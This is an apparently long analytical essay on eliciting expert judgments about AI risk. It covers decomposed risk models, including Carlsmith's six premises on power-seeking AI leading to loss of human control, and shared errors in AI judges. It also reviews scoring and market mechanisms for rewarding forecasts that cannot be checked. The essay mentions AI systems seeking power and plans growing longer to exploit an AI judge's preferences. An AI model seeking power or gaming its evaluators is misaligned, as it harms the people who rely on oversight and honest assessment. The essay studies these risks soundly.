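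Splitting a judgment into several scores also doesn't guarantee that the scores are independent. The psychiatrists rated the severity and likelihood of potential harm from a response, but the two ratings had a correlation of 0.91, so the second added little to the first. The mediating assessments protocol is meant to prevent this by having different people assess different criteria, but the three psychiatrists each rated everything.

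### A chain of risk factors

Instead of scoring criteria, experts can estimate the separate factors that determine a risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine types of cyberattack. The project was led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In each model, the expected damage per year is

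$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attacks per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}.$$

One model covers criminal gangs that lock up the files of small and medium-sized companies and demand a ransom. If the gangs have no help from AI, the estimates are 10 gangs, 200 attacks per gang each year, a 6.4% chance that an attack succeeds and about $0.8 million in damage per successful attack. Multiplying these gives about $102 million in damage a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at several steps, such as breaking in, gaining an administrator's privileges and moving through the company's network.

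Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how these factors would change if the gangs had AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. They used the IDEA procedure, giving private estimates before and after a discussion. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full set of answers was 50 estimates per expert.

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than for probabilities. For quantities, the spread also grew as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 65% of the time, AI can make it at most about 1.5 times as likely, but it could multiply the number of gangs by ten. Closer agreement on the probabilities therefore doesn't necessarily mean the experts understood those factors better.

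One expert, apparently ignoring the baseline, gave an estimate only a third as high. Because the factors are multiplied, a mistake like that makes the total three times too low, however careful the other answers are. Another expert gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability. An online form could catch both by asking people to confirm any answer below the baseline or any row of identical answers. It shouldn't reject these answers automatically, because an expert might really think that unreliable AI advice would hinder a gang.

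The smaller questions made the disagreements more specific. Some experts doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the main obstacle is getting accepted by an established ransomware operation such as LockBit, which demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. A facilitator can look for evidence on either point, which would be harder if the experts had only said that AI would double the damage or multiply it by ten. But the study had no comparison group that estimated the total directly, so we can't tell whether the smaller questions brought the experts closer together. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

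### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known decomposition of catastrophic AI risk is the 2021 *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* by Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith split the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Together, these estimates gave a risk of about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The table shows Carlsmith's original estimates next to those of two invented reviewers.

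| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewer L | Reviewer H |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable and plans strategically | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build such AI so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways than to build a flawed version that people still want to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
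| Some of these systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 99% |
| All six | 5.1% | 1.6% | 12.5% |

L and H are never more than 20 points apart on a premise, but their totals differ by a factor of almost eight because H's answer is higher on every one. If each reviewer were higher on some premises and lower on others, the differences would partly cancel out. Suppose two reviewers' answers typically differ by a factor of 1.3 on each of six premises. Their totals will differ by a factor of about 1.9 if which reviewer is higher varies at random (1.3 to the power √6), and 4.8 if the same reviewer is always higher (1.3⁶). Someone who is generally pessimistic about AI will probably give high answers to most of the premises, so the second case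 may be closer to reality.

Carlsmith's *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects responses from a range of people whom Open Philanthropy asked to review the report. Their totals were much further apart than L's and H's. Answers from Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, implied a risk of 0.4%. A commenter on the same page quotes a total of 0.00002% for the philosopher David Thorstad. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He combined the premises into three groups and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

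The highest of these totals, 77%, is almost four million times the lowest, 0.00002%. Six equal probabilities multiply to the highest total if each is about 96%, and to the lowest if each is about 8%. Splitting the question into smaller ones didn't produce agreement here, but we can't tell whether it reduced disagreement without the same reviewers' direct estimates of the overall probability.

Splitting the risk into smaller questions can still help people agree about a safety proposal. Suppose L and H both think that a new training method would halve the probability of the third premise without changing the others. They then agree that it would halve the total risk, even though L expects a reduction of 0.8 percentage points and H expects 6.3. This calculation would be wrong if the method also changed the probability of another premise, for example by making companies more willing to deploy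 powerful AI.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Some critics of Carlsmith's approach think that multiplying many probabilities biases the answer downwards, an error they call the multiple-stage fallacy. When estimating each premise, people may forget to assume that all the earlier ones are true, or they may be reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability. If the right probability for each of six premises is 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who cautiously gives each one 85% gets 38%. One commenter noted that adding ten irrelevant conditions, each given 99% out of modesty, would cut an estimate by about a tenth.

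Garfinkel was surprised by the 0.4% and would have expected closer to a couple of percent. If the right figure was 2%, each of the six answers only had to be about a quarter too low to produce the difference. Garfinkel thought the number of steps might have biased the result downward somewhat, and Carlsmith agreed that this was possible.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct as long as every premise is necessary and each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. Any bias then comes from the estimates. The direct estimate may also be wrong, since a question that names a vivid cause may push it up, as may have happened in the AI Impacts survey.

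A sensible check is to ask experts for a direct estimate as well as answers to the smaller questions. When 21 superforecasters later reviewed the report, their survey explained the objection and asked whether the product of their answers differed from the estimate they would have given directly. An expert who finds a large gap can work out which answer to change. Soares's objection is harder to address this way because it concerns the choice of steps. Soares thought it was more natural to list what has to go right for humanity to survive, much like the concerned camp in the adversarial collaboration. Asking half of a panel to use the report's steps and the other half to use Soares's list would show how much the choice matters.

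### AI judges and shared error

An organiser can have an AI system apply a rubric or estimate a factor hundreds of times for little money. Averaging the answers does not remove any error they share, just as with a panel of people.

Suppose an AI judge scores a set of proposals whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1 point. Its scores contain two kinds of error. One varies from run to run, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The other is the same in every run for a given proposal and has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across proposals. This second error might arise, for instance, because the judge always overrates proposals that use fashionable terms.

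| | Correlation with another set of runs | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Average of 100 runs | 0.997 | 0.55 |

The average of 100 runs is almost perfectly repeatable and only slightly more accurate than a single run.

SaferAI's study gives some evidence that real AI estimators share errors, or at least opinions. The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five different expert personas and had it estimate the same ransomware factors as the human experts. For probabilities, its estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities, they were often lower, by as much as 70%. If the estimates for the number of gangs, the number of attacks and the damage were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The five personas also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, which could reflect better judgment but could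 equally be because all five were the same model. On some factors, the AI estimators predicted that gangs would benefit less from a more capable AI, which contradicted their instructions.

An AI judge can match human scores on average and still be bad at choosing between proposals. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) had people and several AI models apply the same rubric to 70 short research proposals by student teams. About half the teams had worked with AI. Of the models, GPT-4.1 gave scores closest to the human ones, but it often ranked the proposals differently. It also scored the AI-assisted proposals higher, while the human reviewers showed essentially no such preference. The teams with and without AI had mostly worked on different research questions, so the difference in GPT-4.1's scores may have come from the topics. Either way, running the model again would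 not have removed it.

A detailed rubric can help an AI judge, but the best rubrics may not be available for safety proposals. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used AI to extract from published papers criteria for judging research plans, and human experts approved 84% of them. Those criteria benefited from hindsight, since each came from a paper whose plan had already worked. No such paper exists for an untested way of preventing an AI catastrophe.

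The AI judge in that study also checked each part of a plan against seven general rules, one of which was "no overlooked flaws". No rubric can list flaws that its author hasn't thought of, so this rule depends on the judge's own ability to find them. Early in training, the plans became much longer, partly because AI judges tend to favour longer answers, and the researchers had to limit their length. If a funder announced that an AI judge would screen alignment proposals, applicants would probably find and exploit preferences like this one.

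An organiser can estimate the shared error by planting known flaws in some proposals. If an AI judge misses the same flaw in all 100 runs, a different model or a human reviewer is more likely to find it than another 100 runs.

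## Can experts be rewarded for accuracy when no outcome can be observed?

An expert who spends a week thinking about a safety proposal usually earns the same fee as one who guesses, whatever rubric or procedure the panel uses. Forecasting tournaments avoid this by paying for accuracy, but they need an outcome to check the forecasts against. Open Philanthropy found that past long-range forecasting exercises usually gave forecasters weak or unclear incentives to be accurate. For forecasts about AI catastrophe, the organiser may never have an outcome to base payment on.

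### How to pay for an honest probability

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the forecast $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 10% gets a penalty of 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't.

Suppose the forecaster really believes that the probability is $q$. The penalty they should expect for reporting $p$ is

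$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $p = q$, so reporting their true belief gives them the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Many reasonable-looking rules aren't proper, including one that sets the penalty equal to the distance between forecast and outcome. Under that rule, someone who believed 10% would expect to lose $0.1(1-p) + 0.9p$, which is lowest at $p = 0$, so they would do best to say 0%.

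The Brier score gives forecasters little reason to be careful about very small probabilities. At $1,000 per penalty point, a forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1% should expect to lose only 8 cents. For risks to human survival, Karger and colleagues therefore prefer a logarithmic score, in which the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. At the same price per point, the expected loss from the same misreport is $14. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets an infinite penalty.

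Neither rule helps if the event being forecast could prevent the expert from collecting the payment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the company is to go bankrupt this quarter and promises to reward accuracy at the end of the quarter. The employee can collect the reward only if the company survives, so answering zero earns the most, whatever the real risk. Experts estimating the risk of human extinction have the same incentive to answer zero.

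An estimate of how much a law reduces risk combines two forecasts, one of the risk with the law and one of the risk without it. A government either passes the law or doesn't, so it can score at most one of these forecasts, even if the harm would occur soon.

### Predicting the other team

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. The organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each forecaster based on how close their answer is to the other team's median. The organiser can work out the payments the next day, even for a question about 2100. If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their own best estimate of the truth should also be a good guess at that team's median.

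A lazy answer can also be stable when forecasters are rewarded for agreeing, as Karger and colleagues show with an imaginary example. Anna, Bob and Charlie have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If Bob and Charlie say 0, Anna can win only by saying 0 too, whatever her model shows. The other two answers are stable for the same reason, since nobody gains by being the only one to change.

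Karger and colleagues exclude the lazy outcomes with these assumptions:

- Anna always does the work and reports what she finds.
- Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster behaves this way, though they needn't know who.
- The prize is large enough to be worth the effort.
- Everyone expects that forecasters who work hard will arrive at the same answer.

Bob would now certainly lose by saying 0, and the only stable outcome is for all three to say 500 million.

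The last assumption is the doubtful one for AI risk. After eight weeks of discussion, the median estimate was 20% in one camp of the adversarial collaboration and 0.12% in the other. Even if Bob knows that Anna is as diligent as he is, he still has to work out which camp she belongs to, and he can do that without thinking about AI.

People who are paid according to each other's reports sometimes settle on false ones. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers repeatedly played a simple game with this kind of payment. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, while workers on a fixed fee were more truthful. Settling on false reports was unusually easy in this game. Honesty also took no effort, so a fixed fee would probably work less well for a difficult forecast.

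### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies, one of which used questions whose outcomes they could check. In that study, 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021 made ten forecasts for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group competed for $100 prizes for the best Brier-type scores. The second competed for the same prizes by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

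The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better. The main measure uses only each person's middle estimate, and the second uses all five points of the range they gave.

| Group | Main measure | Second measure | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
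| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on the main measure, and both beat the lottery. It did slightly but significantly worse than Brier scoring on the second measure. This is good evidence that people will work to predict a panel they respect. Lehmann also cites an experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events, in which scoring people against a combination of other forecasts improved accuracy about as much as Brier scoring did.

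Lehmann points out an important difference between the experiment and the two-team method. The superforecasters were competing for prizes for accuracy on the real outcomes, which kept the forecasts that participants had to predict close to the truth. When two teams predict only each other, neither is rewarded for accuracy on real outcomes. The participants could also assume that the superforecasters knew more than they did, whereas an alignment researcher might not assume this about a panel on AI risk.

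### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

The other study, from a year earlier, used a question whose answer nobody could check. In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records. Over two weeks, the teams forecast American COVID-19 deaths as things stood and under each of 13 policies (11 single measures and two bundles), assuming the government introduced it immediately. The two teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.83).

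The study also gives a real example of how a difference between medians can mislead. These are the results for five of the policies, with both teams combined.

| Policy | Lives saved, from the difference between median death forecasts | Median of the forecasters' own reductions |
|---|---|---|
| Mask mandate, stay-at-home order and free masks together | 48,800 | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order | 35,000 | 27,500 |
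| Federal mask mandate | 30,000 | 20,750 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 | 23,900 | 22,250 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 15,000 | 0 |

The difference between medians implies that the vaccine prize would save 15,000 lives, though the median forecaster expected it to save none that year. It also reverses the ranking of the mask mandate and the ban on gatherings.

The forecasts of total deaths were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 285,000, and the United States reported almost 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the median forecaster saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. The actual number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. If each policy prevents a fixed share of deaths, these errors don't affect the ranking of the policies, but they do affect the estimated number of lives saved, which a government would compare with the cost.

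Later research gave the ranking mixed support. Some studies also found that bans on large gatherings do comparatively little and that strict mask rules do more than closing schools. But the teams had ranked a stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several studies found only weak evidence for such orders compared with other measures. Karger and colleagues note that the order the teams ranked was stricter than most American ones. Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, that researchers measured what an order adds to existing restrictions while the forecasters counted its total effect. Either explanation could be right, so the later studies can't settle whether the teams were wrong.

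Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by 15% on average. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased in a particular direction, and three thought they knew something the other team didn't.

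### Agreement that the payment itself produces

Two teams that are paid to match each other and read the same sources could agree without being right. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about the COVID-19 study, arguing that even if the forecasters had matched the best scientific paper on the subject, they might simply have found and repeated it.

The mathematical model that Karger and colleagues use to defend their method also shows when it fails. In the model, forecasters care about being right, with weight $\alpha$, and about matching the average forecast, with weight $\pi$, which grows with the prize. Their best answer is

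$$\frac{\alpha \times \text{own estimate} + \pi \times \text{expected average of the others}}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

This does no harm in the model, because each forecaster has independent evidence that is right on average, so their own estimate is also their best guess of everyone else's average. But suppose an expert has studied a safeguard closely and thinks it removes 60% of a risk, and expects everyone else to repeat a well-known paper's estimate of 20%. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\pi = 3$, the expert reports 30%. If a larger prize raises $\pi$ to 9, the expert reports 24%. The larger prize may encourage more effort, but it also makes experts' reports reflect less of what only they know.

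Karger and colleagues' remedy for private information is to use large teams that share what they find. If each member of the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). With a team of 12, as in the COVID-19 study, that chance is 28%. If the fact is a confidential result inside an AI company, the chance that everyone misses it could be close to 100%.

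The correlation of 0.83 between the two teams is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. We can treat it as an ordinary correlation and assume that each team's estimate is the sum of the true effect, an error in the sources both teams read, and an error of its own. If the sources are right, each team's estimates have a correlation of 0.91 with the truth (√0.83). If errors in the sources vary as much as the true effects do, that correlation is only 0.64 (√(0.83/2)), even though the two teams agree just as closely. The study had no teams that ranked the policies for a fixed fee, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from the payment.

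In their 2022 report on risks to human survival, Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring as a way to compare measures for reducing those risks. Two teams would predict each other's estimates of how much each measure reduces risk, and policymakers would compare the estimated reductions per dollar. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that the teams may agree because they share misconceptions, and that this problem is worse for policies than for forecasts that can eventually be checked.

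Paying experts to match superforecasters has a further weakness on questions about AI, because many of the superforecasters' answers are already public. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. An expert who knows this and is paid for matching superforecasters has a financial incentive to answer close to 0.38%, even if their own estimate is 20%.

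### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a different method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Everyone answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the group will choose each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted:

$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}.$$

Suppose 100 experts say whether a safeguard would at least halve a risk, and each predicts what percentage of the group will say yes. The 40 who say yes predict 40%, and the 60 who say no predict 20%.

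| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 26% | +0.42 |
| No | 60% | 71% | −0.17 |

"Yes" wins even though most of the experts said no. Those who said no still chose sensibly, given what they believed. They expected 80% of the experts to agree with them and the other camp to predict a lower share, so they expected "no" to be more common than the group as a whole predicted. Under the method's assumptions, everyone expects to score best by answering honestly. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the method doesn't give people in a minority a reason to join the majority.

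Some researchers go further and treat the surprisingly popular answer as the one most likely to be true. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* notes that, unlike a prediction market, this method doesn't require anyone to learn the truth later. The original tests were encouraging, but Lehmann reports that in several later studies the method did little or no better than simpler ones, such as a majority vote.

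On AI risk, the score could easily measure how well each camp knows the other's views. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated the other participants' forecasts. Such overestimates raise the predicted share of worried answers, which lowers the score those answers receive even if the worry is justified.

Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, tested the method by asking people which names and terms they recognised, a third of which were invented. People who competed for a bonus based on the score claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when they also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know. But the researchers had told them that honest answers score higher, and Lehmann argues that most such experiments test only the effect of that statement. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments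 provides better evidence for the scoring formula, because people saw their scores without any explanation and still claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on.

Recognising a name is much easier than forecasting. The method also assumes that everyone starts with the same prior and that people with the same opinion make the same predictions, but Weaver and Prelec say these assumptions don't hold in practice. Lehmann describes a study of long-term energy prices in which the scores made no sense, because experts who expected a moderate or a very large rise in one oil price would have scored well while those who expected something in between would have scored badly. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and advises against using them for real decisions yet because the evidence is sparse and most of them are too complicated for participants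 to understand.

### Conditional markets

In a conditional prediction market, people bet on what will happen if a parliament passes a law, for example, and the organiser cancels the bets if it doesn't. The price has the same flaw as the paired forecasts in the face-mask example, because it partly reflects why the parliament acted. Deciding at random removes this flaw. If a regulator drew lots to decide which data centres must follow a new security rule, the draw would carry no information about how dangerous each one was. But a parliament is unlikely to use this method to decide whether to halt AI training.

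Even a randomised market needs an outcome to determine payments. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes using the last forecast in place of that outcome. Participants forecast in turn, seeing all earlier forecasts, and the market has a fixed chance of closing after each one. If that chance is 5%, the market lasts for 20 forecasts on average. Most participants are paid according to how much their forecast improved on the previous one, measured against the final forecast. The last few get a flat fee because they are so close to the end that paying them by this rule would tempt them to mislead.

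The final forecaster has seen the most information, so their forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth. But the proof that honesty is the best strategy assumes that each person's evidence is independent of the others', given the true answer. Experts who have all read the same flawed paper violate this assumption, as they do in reciprocal scoring. In an experiment that Lehmann reviews, a similar market was as accurate as an ordinary one at estimating the share of black balls in an urn. But few participants passed a comprehension test on the rules, so many may have thought they were in an ordinary market.

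### Short-run questions as stand-ins

An organiser can also pay experts for accuracy on questions that will soon have answers and that seem to bear on the long-run question. Choosing these questions is difficult, and Karger and colleagues' 2022 report suggests a measure for doing so called the evidence ratio. A panel estimates the long-run risk twice, first assuming that the short-run answer is yes and then assuming that it is no. The ratio is the difference between the two average estimates divided by the typical spread of opinion within each set. If the averages are 20% and 8%, and the standard deviation is 6 percentage points in both cases, the ratio is 2.

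A high ratio shows that the panel agrees on what a short-run result would mean, but the panel could still be wrong. If everyone accepts the same mistaken theory, a question based on it will score very well. In the search for decisive questions by 2030, the difficulty was instead that the two camps disagreed about what the results would mean.

Choice-matching, another method in Lehmann's review, groups experts by their answer to a question that can't be checked, such as whether audits prevent catastrophes. Each expert's pay depends partly on how well the rest of their group predicts something that can be checked, such as how many flaws an audit finds next month. Experts who doubt the value of audits will say so if they expect fellow doubters to predict best. If they see no connection between the two questions, the payment gives them no reason to answer the first honestly. A study in Warsaw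 linked willingness to pay for solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought the two went together, and 25% thought people who would spend more on one would spend less on the other.

Finding the good forecasters also takes many stand-in questions. According to Telling the Future's *the forecasting proficiency test*, it takes about 100 questions to separate consistently accurate people from lucky ones. So far, 38 of the 2022 tournament's questions have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that neither side of the dispute about long-run risk was more accurate on them.

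If an organiser can check at least some answers, checking them seems better than having experts predict each other's. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) compared a simple method with many that are based on matching other people's reports. The simple method checks each person against a trusted evaluation with some probability and otherwise pays a flat fee. It gave stronger incentives for honesty and needed fewer checks.

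A funder with 20 alignment proposals could ask experts to predict how each would perform on a broad audit, then choose two at random, test them, and pay for accuracy on those. The experts wouldn't know which two, so they would have a reason to take care over all 20. Each forecast would have a 10% chance of counting, so the reward for accuracy would have to be ten times as large to give the same incentive as testing everything. The funder would still be paying for accurate predictions of audit results, not of the risk of catastrophe.
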